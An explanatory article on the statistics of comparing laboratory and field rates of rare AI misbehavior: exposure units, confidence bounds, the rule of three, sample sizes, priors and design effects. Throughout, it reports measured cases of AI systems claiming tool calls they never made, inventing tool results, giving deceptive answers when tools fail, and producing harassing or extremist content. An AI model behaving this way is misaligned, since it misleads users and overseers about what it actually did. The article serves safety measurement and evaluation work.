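# Checking Rare AI Misbehavior Rates Against Field Data: Sample Sizes, Bounds and Study Design

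## Laboratory rates, field rates and what it means for them to agree

Companies that build AI systems test them for misbehavior before release. Testers run the system many times and label each run as showing a defined misbehavior or not. The *laboratory rate* is the share of test runs, conducted before or outside deployment, that show the misbehavior. The *field rate* is the share of real deployment use in which the same misbehavior occurs. Nobody can measure the field rate until people are using the system, and measuring it for a rare misbehavior can take a very large amount of use.

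A laboratory rate matters mostly as a prediction of the field rate. Developers rely on these predictions when deciding whether to release a model, and some of the rates go into estimates of catastrophic risk, so they are worth checking against field data. The comparison tends to go wrong because the two rates count different things or because there are too few events to estimate either one well.

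### One misbehavior, from test to deployment

An AI assistant sometimes claims to have run a tool it did not run. A tool is any program that a language model can call while it works, such as a web search or a calendar. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the program and returns the result. If the model skips the call and reports a result anyway, a user who asks for the weather in Mumbai gets a temperature that no program looked up.

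Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted such cases on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, where the log shows whether a call executed. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of runs reported tool results when no call had executed. Much of this came from the harness, which accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of output, so a model that wrote both ended the run before the call could execute. Small changes to the instructions also affect the rate. The benchmark in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) forces a tool call and guarantees that the result is useless. Under these conditions, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.87% when the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had worked. A laboratory rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up,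 and the same model may have a very different rate in another harness.

The best-documented case with field data comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracks a category named "Lying About Tools", which covers misstating a tool's output and inventing results. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and had the newer GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another language model with fixed instructions graded the replies. The forecast was 198.2 cases per 100,000 assistant turns (replies). The same grader found 206.8 in real GPT-5.4 traffic. The field rate for GPT-5.2 had been 65.0, so the forecast closely predicted the roughly threefold rise. The researchers fixed the forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the field results.

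Most laboratory tests differ greatly from ordinary traffic. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), testers disabled the model's browsing tool or made it return errors, then asked questions that needed it. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking answered deceptively in 11% of cases and its predecessor o3 in 61%. On conversations representative of real use, a monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's. The test rates are roughly five and thirteen times higher, but that doesn't make them wrong, because the test put every run in a situation that most users rarely meet, while the monitor counted all kinds of deception, with or without a browser.

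The laboratory and field rates can be used to check each other only if both rest on the same definition of the misbehavior, and every formula for comparing them assumes this. In practice, the same grader must apply the same written criteria to the same parts of the transcript. Williams and colleagues did this by freezing the grader's instructions before release and running them again afterwards. Even with unchanged instructions, a grader misses some cases and wrongly flags others.

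### What the rate is a rate of

The *exposure unit* of a rate is whatever its denominator counts, such as turns, sessions, tasks or hours of an agent's work. The choice of unit changes the rate a great deal.

Suppose that in one week an assistant produces 100,000 turns in 10,000 sessions of ten turns each, and that these sessions serve 4,000 tasks. Reviewers find 200 turns with a false claim of tool use. These turns fall in 120 sessions, which belong to 90 tasks.

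| Exposure unit | Number of units | Units with at least one false claim | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Session | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% (1 in 83) |
| Task | 4,000 | 90 | 2.25% (1 in 44) |

All three rates are correct, and a developer's forecast of 1 in 500 could be fully consistent with an auditor's measurement of 1 in 44.

Multiplying the per-turn rate by the number of turns does not give the per-session rate. Ten turns at 0.2% each would suggest 2% per session, but the actual figure is 1.2%. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many conversational turns, proves that the chance of at least one event in a conversation is at most the sum of the chances in its turns. The gap depends on how strongly the events bunch together.

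In real data the gap can be large. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied a different fault of coding agents, tool calls that cannot work because they refer to a file or package that does not exist. It found 9,595 such calls among 120,801, or about 8%. Of 4,398 trajectories, each being one agent's whole attempt at a problem, 1,931 (43.9%) contained at least one such call. Trajectories averaged about 27 calls. If the faults had been independent and every trajectory had been that length, about 90% of trajectories would have contained one.

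Leaving out the denominator is worse than choosing an awkward one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the records of self-driving test cars in California, where companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove far more, so Zoox's rate was about seven times as high (0.593 per 1,000 miles, against 0.083 for Waymo). For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest using hours of work or tool calls in place of miles. They also point out that collections of incident reports cannot yield rates, because they rarely record exposure.

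### Counts, expected counts and bounds

Suppose each of N units shows the misbehavior with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of events K then follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N units are bad. The expected number of bad units is N times p, which is 5 when p is 10 in 100,000 and N is 50,000 turns.

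When p is small and N is large, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. Write λ (lambda) for the expected count Np. The *Poisson distribution* is

P(K = k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

and it needs only λ. In the example, the chance of seeing no events at all is 0.00674 by either formula. The Poisson form also handles exposure that does not come in separate trials, such as miles or agent-hours: λ is then the rate per hour times the number of hours.

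The spread of a Poisson count is about the square root of its expected value. If a forecast of 10 in 100,000 is correct, a sample of 50,000 turns has 5 expected events. The observed count will land between 2 and 9 about 93% of the time, which means an observed rate between 4 and 18 in 100,000. With 1,400 expected events, the spread is under 3% of the expected count. Precision depends on the number of events, so 50,000 turns is a small sample if the misbehavior is rare enough.

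A *confidence bound* is a limit on the rate, calculated from a count. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a count no higher than the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. Two events in 50,000 turns give a bound of about 12.6 in 100,000. At that rate the expected count would be 6.3, and a Poisson count with mean 6.3 is two or fewer 5% of the time. With no events in N trials, the bound is about 3/N (the *rule of three*), so no events in 50,000 turns give a bound of about 6 in 100,000.

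The 95% describes the method, which over repeated use gives a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular rate has a 95% probability of lying below this particular bound, which would also require a prior view of which rates are plausible. The bound is not a best guess either. Zero events in 50,000 turns are reasonably consistent with a true rate of 5 in 100,000, but they fit a rate of 1 in a billion better. The calculation covers only chance in the sampling, so the bound does not allow for a grader that overlooks half the cases or for users who behave differently next month.

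### Three kinds of claim

A laboratory result can be used to predict a point estimate of the field rate ("10 in 100,000"), an upper bound on it ("below 1 in a million") or a direction of change ("rarer than in the last model"), and each kind of prediction is refuted by different evidence.

A point estimate is almost never exactly right, and with enough data the difference becomes detectable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast harassing content at 36.5 per 100,000 turns, and the field rate was 63.4. On roughly 700,000 graded turns, that means about 256 expected events against 444 observed, a gap of nearly twelve standard deviations. Yet for many purposes a forecast within a factor of two is good, so a point estimate needs a stated tolerance. The convenient measure is the *multiplicative error*, the larger of forecast/observed and observed/forecast.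 In the paper's example, if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of 1.5 means a forecast of either 15 or 6.67. The harassment forecast was off by a factor of 1.7, and the forecast for lying about tools by 1.04.

With a tolerance of a factor of two, the claim "10 in 100,000" becomes "between 5 and 20 in 100,000", and a field check refutes it when the whole confidence interval for the field rate falls outside that range. If the check covers 200,000 turns, 60 events give a 95% interval of about 23 to 39 in 100,000, which refutes the claim. Thirty events give about 10 to 21, which doesn't refute the claim but doesn't quite establish it either, because the interval extends slightly above 20.

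The ratio is zero or undefined when one of the counts is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by using (K + ½)/(N + 1) in place of K/N, but when K is zero, the resulting estimate mostly reflects the sample size. Observing no events in 50,000 turns gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, and observing none in 500,000 gives about 1 in a million, whatever the true rate is.

An upper bound on a rate is wrong only if the true rate is higher. To refute "below 1 in a million", a field check has to find more events than a rate of 1 in a million would plausibly produce. In a million sessions, that means at least four events, because a true rate of exactly 1 in a million yields four or more only 2% of the time but three or more 8% of the time. Two events are enough in 100,000 sessions, and one is enough in 10,000. A small sample can therefore refute a claim that is badly wrong, but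 supporting the claim takes about 3 million sessions, even with no events, before the 95% upper bound falls to 1 in a million.

Testing a claim that a behavior will be rarer or more common in a new model requires field data on both models. A claim of "rarer" is refuted if the new rate exceeds the old one by more than chance allows. A forecast can get the direction right and the size wrong. For extremist content, the GPT-5.2 field rate was 0.9 per 100,000 and the GPT-5.4 forecast was 1.3. The rate did rise, but to 4.6, about 3.5 times the forecast. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, both direction and size were wrong: the old field rate was 11.0, the forecast was 1.7 and the observed rate was 35.2. The harassment result is less clear. The forecast implied a fall from 56.0 to 36.5, and the observed rate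 was 63.4, but GPT-5.2's rate rested on only about 200,000 conversations, so chance could account for a rise that small. When two models have nearly the same rate, a direction claim may stay undecided for a long time, but the answer usually matters little.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion

The rates that matter for AI safety span many powers of ten. The table shows each rate alongside a fairly large laboratory test of 10,000 runs and a service that handles a million sessions a day. The unit of exposure is always the session.

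| Rate | Expected events in 10,000 test runs | Expected events at a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 a day |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1 in 10 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 days |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 1 in 2.7 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001 | 1 in 2,700 years |

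GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 1 in 480 turns, near the top of this range, and produced extremist content in about 1 in 22,000, a little lower. Direct simulation cannot measure rates much below that. OpenAI put the lowest rate its method can measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages and warned that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

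Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples while the deployed model handles billions of queries a day. A misbehavior can therefore be absent from every test and still be routine in use. At a million sessions a day, a 1-in-a-million event happens once a day on average, though about 37% of days would have none and others would have two or three. If a single occurrence would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one over some period is more useful than the average. At the same million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in a billion gives an expected 0.37 events a year and about a 31% chance of at least one in that year.

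## Sample sizes for bounding a rate and for comparing two rates

### The bound from zero events

The rule of three follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 300 clean runs the bound is 0.00994, or about 1 in 101.

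Taking logarithms of both sides gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 2.996/N, which rounds to 3/N, the rule of three. For 300 runs it gives 1 in 100. The rule gives a slightly high limit, but the error matters only in tiny samples. For ten clean runs, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, applied the rule to a screening test for newborns that had given about 13,000 correct negatives in a row. The exact limit there is 2.9954/13,000.

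According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the medical literature was discussing the rule by 1975, and its origin is unknown. Most people trace it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended "Hanley's simple formula" to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

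*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 article. An established contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on its rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

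If the accepted error is α instead of 0.05, the bound becomes ln(1/α)/N, which is 4.6/N at 99% confidence. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses the exact form at 99%. Bounding the chance of an event at 10%, 5%, 2% or 1% then takes 44, 90, 228 or 459 episodes without one, while the approximation gives 46, 92, 230 and 460. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which reserves 2.5% for each tail and so has an upper limit of 3.7/N for zero events, so two teams can publish different "95%" limits from the same event-free sample.

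The N probabilities can be multiplied together only if the runs are independent. In a laboratory, the designer can arrange this. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, gave every run its own random seed for this reason. The study also checked the simulated environment before relying on any rate, and found that separately seeded copies given identical actions produced the same records apart from clock times. Independence is harder to get in the field, where sessions from one user or one task tend to resemble each other, and the resulting design effect reduces the effective sample size below N.

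With independent sessions, the number of clean sessions needed to establish a bound is 3 or 4.6 divided by the target rate.

| Bound to establish | Clean sessions, 95% | Clean sessions, 99% | Time to collect the 95% sample at a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 7 hours |
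| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 8.2 years |

The last column assumes that a reviewer checks every session and misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of the true events, every figure in the table doubles. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more data, while bounding a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much, so a designer who can collect more data will usually do better to raise the confidence than to aim for the lower rate.

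### When a few events turn up

After k events, the bound comes from finding the expected Poisson count λ for which

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!) = 0.05

and dividing it by N. With one event the equation is e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, and λ is 4.74.

| Events seen | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 4.6/N |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 6.6/N |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 8.4/N |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 10.0/N |
| 4 | 9.2/N | 11.6/N |

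One event in 3 million sessions raises the bound from 1 in a million to 1.6 in a million. Getting back to 1 in a million takes about 4.7 million sessions in total, with no further event.

A study that plans for zero events can therefore fail even when the system is well within its limit. Suppose the developer wants to show a rate below 1 in a million and the true rate is 1 in 4 million. A sample of 3 million sessions has 0.75 expected events and only a 47% chance of containing none. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* gives a similar case. Its auditors ran 96 episodes to establish a 5% limit, but if the true rate were 1%, there would be only a 38% chance that all 96 had no events.

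The developer can fix this by collecting more data and allowing some events. With 6.3 million sessions and up to two events allowed, a system with a true rate of 1 in 4 million passes about 79% of the time, while a system at or above the limit of 1 in a million still passes no more than 5% of the time. A system whose true rate is half the limit needs about 19.4 million sessions, with up to 12 events allowed, to have roughly an 82% chance of passing. The developer must choose the sample size and the permitted number of events before seeing the data, because repeatedly checking the count and using it to decide when to stop makes these bounds too low.

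### How much a prior changes the answer

The rule of three uses only the sample. A Bayesian calculation combines the sample with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the rates that seemed plausible before the test, to get a *posterior*. The posterior gives the probability that the rate is below any given value.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for the share of independent trials that produce an event. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and carries as much information as a + b earlier trials with a events. After k events in N new trials, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + N − k). The Gamma distribution works the same way for a rate per hour or per mile. If the prior is equivalent to a events in b units of exposure, then after k events in T more units the posterior is equivalent to a + k events in b + T units. At low rates, the two methods give almost the same numbers.

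Neither a nor b has to be a whole number, and the choice of a matters a great deal when nothing has gone wrong. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After N clean runs, it puts the 95% limit at about 3/(N + 1), which is essentially the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, puts it at about 1.9/N. For 10,000 clean runs, the limits are about 3 and 1.9 in 10,000. As a shrinks towards zero, the limit does too. Winkler and colleagues conclude that priors with such different results can't all be "noninformative" in this setting.

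With no events, the uniform limit is 1.56 times the Jeffreys limit after 10,000 runs or 10 billion, because the ratio depends only on the priors' values of a. The ratio shrinks as events occur. The uniform and Jeffreys limits are 4.7/N and 3.9/N after one event, and 9.2/N and 8.5/N after four. Under the flat Gamma prior (a = 1, b = 0), the Bayesian limits equal the frequentist ones in the table above for any number of events.

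Informative priors change the upper limit much more. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean at the old agent's 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, which corresponds to Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients with no events, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They varied the strength of the prior from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000 with its mean fixed, and the limit never rose above 0.4%.

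The same can happen with a language model. Suppose an earlier model fabricated tool results in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and the developer gives the new model a Gamma prior equivalent to half an event in 50,000 sessions. Before any testing, the 95% limit is 3.8 in 100,000. After 10,000 clean laboratory runs it is 3.2 in 100,000. This is about a tenth of the 3 in 10,000 given by the rule of three, but nearly all of the difference comes from the prior. After a million clean field sessions the limit is 1.8 in a million, against 3 in a million without the prior, and by then the data outweigh the prior.

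Winkler and colleagues argue for informative priors all the same. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react badly, which no radiologist believes, and it seems no more reasonable for a deployed assistant. I think their argument is right when someone has to decide whether to use the agent, but checking a laboratory rate is a different task. If the prior for the field rate comes from the laboratory result, the posterior already depends on the number under test and can't be an independent check on it. It is safer to publish the count, the denominator and the prior-free bound, and to show any Bayesian limit next to the prior that produced it.

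Using an upper bound as an estimate in further calculations can also give misleading results. *The First Positive* describes a newborn who was the first baby to test positive for a very rare disorder, after those 13,000 negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.7% chance that she has the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead used the posterior mean, 1 in 14,000, and got 5.3%. The upper bound made the disorder look less likely than it was. Similarly, using an upper bound for a grader's false-positive rate can understate the share of its flags that are genuine.

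Multiplying bounds together errs in the other direction, by being too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this as a shortcoming of the rule of three, because the pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. Suppose a failure requires two independent steps, and neither step has occurred in 1,000 trials of its own. Each step's rate has an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, and the product of the bounds is 9 in a million. With flat priors on both rates, the 95% limit on the product is about 4 in a million, and 9 in a million is roughly the 99.2% limit.

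### Comparing two counts

An upper bound is enough to support a claim that a rate is below 1 in a million. A test of whether a laboratory rate and a field rate agree must use both counts, because both are subject to chance.

Let the laboratory show k₁ events in N₁ runs and the field k₂ events in N₂ sessions. The estimated ratio is R = (k₂/N₂)/(k₁/N₁). Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, since twice as high and half as high are then equally far from zero. The spread of about √k in a Poisson count k is a relative spread of 1/√k, which is also the approximate standard error of its logarithm. The errors of two independent counts add as squares, so the standard error of ln R is

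s = √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

and the 95% interval runs from R divided by e^(1.96s) to R multiplied by e^(1.96s).

With 12 events in 100,000 laboratory runs and 30 in 100,000 field sessions, R is 2.5 and s is 0.34. The interval is 1.3 to 4.9, so the field rate is higher than the laboratory rate, but we can't tell from these data whether it is more than twice as high.

The denominators do not appear in s, which depends mostly on the smaller count. If the laboratory study recorded only 5 events, s can't fall below 1/√5, or 0.45, however many field sessions are included, and the comparison will reliably detect only differences of about 3.5-fold or more. If the laboratory rate is based on hundreds of events, 1/k₁ is close to zero and the precision depends almost entirely on the field count.

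### Small counts and zeros

The formula fails when either count is zero, because 1/k is then infinite. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* describes how medical papers often conclude in this case that the sample was too small. That is a mistake when the other group had a fair number of events, since zero events in one group and a dozen in the other is strong evidence of a difference.

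An exact test avoids the problem by treating the total number of events, K = k₁ + k₂, as fixed. If the two rates are equal, the field count k₂ follows a binomial distribution with K trials and probability N₂/(N₁ + N₂), the field's share of the total exposure. The p-value is the chance, under this distribution, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

Suppose the laboratory and the field each have 100,000 sessions, with no events in the laboratory and 12 in the field. If the two rates were equal, the chance that all 12 events would fall in the field is (½)^12, or 1 in 4,096. By the same method, the field rate is at least 3.5 times the laboratory rate, with 95% confidence.

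A difference can also be significant at the 0.05 level under the approximate test but not under the exact test. With 3 events against 11 at equal exposure, the log-ratio formula gives a two-sided p-value of 0.046 and the exact test gives 0.057. A designer who expects fewer than about ten events in either group should plan on using the exact test.

### How many events a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists, and 80% is the usual target. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimated ln R is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true ln R has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. With k events on each side, s is √(2/k), and solving for k gives

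k = 2 · (2.80)² / (ln R)² ≈ 15.7 / (ln R)²

For a factor of 2, (ln R)² is 0.48 and k is about 33 events on each side. A factor of 1.5 takes about 95 events per side, and a factor of 3 about 13. The table converts these counts into sessions on the side with the lower rate. The other side needs only 1/R as many sessions because its rate is R times as high.

| Lower of the two rates | To detect a factor of 3 (13 events a side) | Factor of 2 (33 events a side) | Factor of 1.5 (95 events a side) |
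|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13,000 | 33,000 | 95,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 130,000 | 330,000 | 950,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million | 9.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 13 million | 33 million | 95 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 130 million | 330 million | 950 million |
| 1 in a billion | 13 billion | 33 billion | 95 billion |

If both sides have the same number of sessions, detecting a true twofold difference in rates takes about 25 events on the side with the lower rate and 49 on the other. When the lower rate is 1 in 100,000, that means 2.5 million sessions on each side. The approximation is rough at 13 events a side, so it's worth recomputing the power with the exact test.

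The number of laboratory runs usually limits the comparison. A test of 10,000 runs yields 33 events only if the misbehavior occurs in at least about 1 run in 300. If it is rarer, direct counting in a test of that size can't support a factor-of-two comparison, even if the service handles a million sessions a day.

Failing to detect a difference does not establish agreement either. Showing that two rates agree within a factor of 2 requires the whole 95% interval for R to lie between ½ and 2. If the true rates are identical, about 44 events on each side give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. Confirming agreement therefore takes somewhat more data than detecting a twofold difference.

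Drug safety studies have the same planning problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports a field study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver event, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the planners expected about 16 liver events, which makes the chance of seeing none about 1 in 9 million. They therefore added comparison groups, one of them with 10,000 patients.

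The planners' power calculation assumed a lower rate, 0.5% in the comparison group. That implies about 6 events against 50, enough to detect roughly a 3.3-fold difference with 80% power. The plan states 80% power for a "non-inferiority ratio limit of 1.05", which means ruling out an increase of more than 5%. If the limit applies to the ratio of rates, and methoxyflurane and its comparators are equally risky, that takes more than 5,000 events in each group. The stated power can hold only if the planners expected methoxyflurane to be much safer or set the limit on some other scale.

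### What a clean sample can refute

Zero events in a laboratory test rule out fewer possible rates than zero events in a much larger field sample. Zero events in 10,000 laboratory runs give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. If the field then shows 10 events in a million sessions, the field rate is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the laboratory test would produce 0.1 events on average and find none 90% of the time, so the two results are consistent. Even at a field rate of 1 in 10,000, the laboratory test would find no events 37% of the time. The field result contradicts the laboratory result only if the field rate exceeds about 3 in 10,000, which means more than 300 events in the million sessions.

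Now suppose that the developer forecast a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a million field sessions contain no events. If the forecast were correct, the expected number of events would be 10, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The forecast was too high, by a factor of at least 3.3 at 95% confidence. A sample of 300,000 clean sessions would have been enough to reject it at the 5% level, but 100,000 would not, because a clean sample of that size would occur 37% of the time even if the forecast were correct.

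That calculation assumes the forecast has no uncertainty, and the conclusion can change once uncertainty in the laboratory estimate is included. If the forecast came from 10 events in a million laboratory runs, the exact test still rejects equality (p = 0.002). If it came from one event in 100,000 runs, the forecast is still 1 in 100,000, but the test depends only on the probability that a single event among the 1.1 million runs and sessions combined falls in the laboratory's 100,000. That probability is 9%, so the million clean sessions do not show that the laboratory and field rates differ.

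### Zeros in developers' documents

All of these comparisons require a count and a denominator from the developer. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) audited how eight developers report zero or near-zero results, using one claim from each, drawn from documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. He found a count for three of the claims, which came from OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three concern dangerous capabilities, so the events counted are successes at a task, but the arithmetic is the same as for misbehavior. The last column below shows what the rule's exact form would give if the counted units were independent random draws.

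| Model | Reported result | What the denominator counts | 95% bound under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

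These bounds are already loose, and the independence they assume does not hold, because attempts at the same challenge share its difficulty. Treating Claude's four challenges as 120 independent attempts would give a bound of 2.5%, which is far too optimistic. The 30 failures at each challenge show that the chance of success per attempt was below about 9.5% on that challenge, but they are little evidence about a fifth challenge, which might be easy. Developers also choose their challenges rather than drawing them at random from the tasks users bring, so it is unclear what population even the 53% describes.

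Another difficulty is that counting a challenge as solved when any attempt succeeds makes the result depend on how many attempts the testers allowed. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would solve a challenge 23% of the time with 5 attempts and 79% of the time with 30. Gemini's 13 challenges had varying numbers of attempts, so they are not 13 trials of the same kind. Singh makes the general point that such task and attempt counts can't be treated as counts of independent trials in a sample-size calculation.

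The selected claims from four other developers had no denominator. Amazon reported that Nova Premier stayed within its thresholds, xAI reported that Grok 4 was below professional level, and Meta reported that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini. For Mistral, Singh found no qualifying document among 50 news posts. Singh selected the earliest qualifying document, and all seven selected documents date from 2025, so the audit does not measure how common the practice is or whether it has since improved. A developer may also give the denominator elsewhere.

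A bare "0%" like Microsoft's can come from very different evidence. Four events in 1,000 tests and none in 100,000 are both 0% when rounded to a whole percent, but the 95% upper bound is about 9 in 1,000 for the first sample and 3 in 100,000 for the second, which is roughly 300 times lower.

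## Differences between users, tasks and weeks

Every formula in the previous section uses the same failure probability for all runs or sessions. In real use, a few customers may run automated jobs that constantly trigger a fault, while most people never encounter it. Whether this variation makes a bound invalid depends mainly on how the developer sampled the sessions.

Suppose 1% of users encounter the misbehavior in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, the other 99% never encounter it, and all users are equally active. The average rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the developer draws 300,000 sessions at random from all use, each has a 1% chance of coming from an affected user and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing the misbehavior, so its overall chance equals the average rate. The chance that none of the 300,000 sessions shows the misbehavior is 5%, the same as if every user had the same rate.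 For random draws, the binomial bound on the average rate therefore holds however uneven the rates are.

Now suppose the 300,000 sessions come from 30 users with 10,000 sessions each. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30 belongs to the affected 1%, in which case the sample will contain no misbehavior. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, but that bound no longer has 95% confidence.

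The bound can also fail if the laboratory's mix of tasks differs from users'. And a subgroup's rate can be well above a bound on the average. In a random sample of 300,000 sessions, only about 3,000 come from a group that makes up 1% of use. If none of those sessions shows misbehavior, the upper bound on that group's rate is about 1 in 1,000.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Laboratory tests are prone to the problem of the 30 heavy users, because testers usually write a limited number of tasks and run each one many times. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the runs of one task turn out. If p_i is the chance of misbehavior on task i and p̄ is the average of these chances over all tasks, then

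ρ = (variance of p_i across tasks) / (p̄ · (1 − p̄))

ρ is 0 when every task has the same rate, and 1 when each task either always or never produces the misbehavior. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies ρ to repeated runs of AI agents and notes that it depends on both the spread of difficulty in the task set and how consistently the agent behaves. A developer therefore can't reuse a model's ρ from one set of tasks on a different set.

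The *beta-binomial model* is the standard way to put ρ into a calculation. Each task first draws its own rate from a Beta distribution with mean p̄, and its runs then follow the binomial distribution at that rate. The two parameters of the Beta distribution are a = p̄(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)/ρ. With m runs per task, the variance of the overall rate is larger than the binomial formula gives by the *design effect*

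D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by D gives the effective number of independent runs. For 100 tasks with 100 runs each, no events and ρ = 0.3, D is 30.7, so the 10,000 runs count as about 326 independent runs.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective runs | 3 / effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 326 | 0.92% |
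| 0.75 | 75.3 | 133 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0% |

Running the same 100 tasks more times helps little, because at ρ = 0.3 the effective number of runs can't exceed 100/0.3, or about 333, even with a million runs per task.

The last column is an approximation, because the design effect describes variance and a zero-event bound depends on the probability of seeing no events. Under the beta-binomial model, the 95% bound at ρ = 0.3 is 0.32%, about a third of the approximate 0.92%. The 100 clean tasks show that at most about 3% of tasks would produce any event in 100 runs. In this model, a task that produces any event does so in about 11 of its 100 runs on average, and 11% of 3% is about 0.32%. The lower figure relies on the Beta distribution having the right shape at rates nobody has observed, so a designer who uses it has to defend that shape as well as the value of ρ.

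A clean sample can't be used to estimate ρ, because with no events the variance between tasks and the variance within tasks are both zero, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. The cautious choice is then to use the number of distinct tasks as the sample size. With the 100 tasks here, that gives a bound of 3/100, or about 3%. This bound holds for any distribution of rates across tasks, because the chance of 100 clean tasks at a given average rate is greatest when some tasks always fail and the rest never do. It requires testers to draw the tasks at random from the tasks of interest, which they rarely do.

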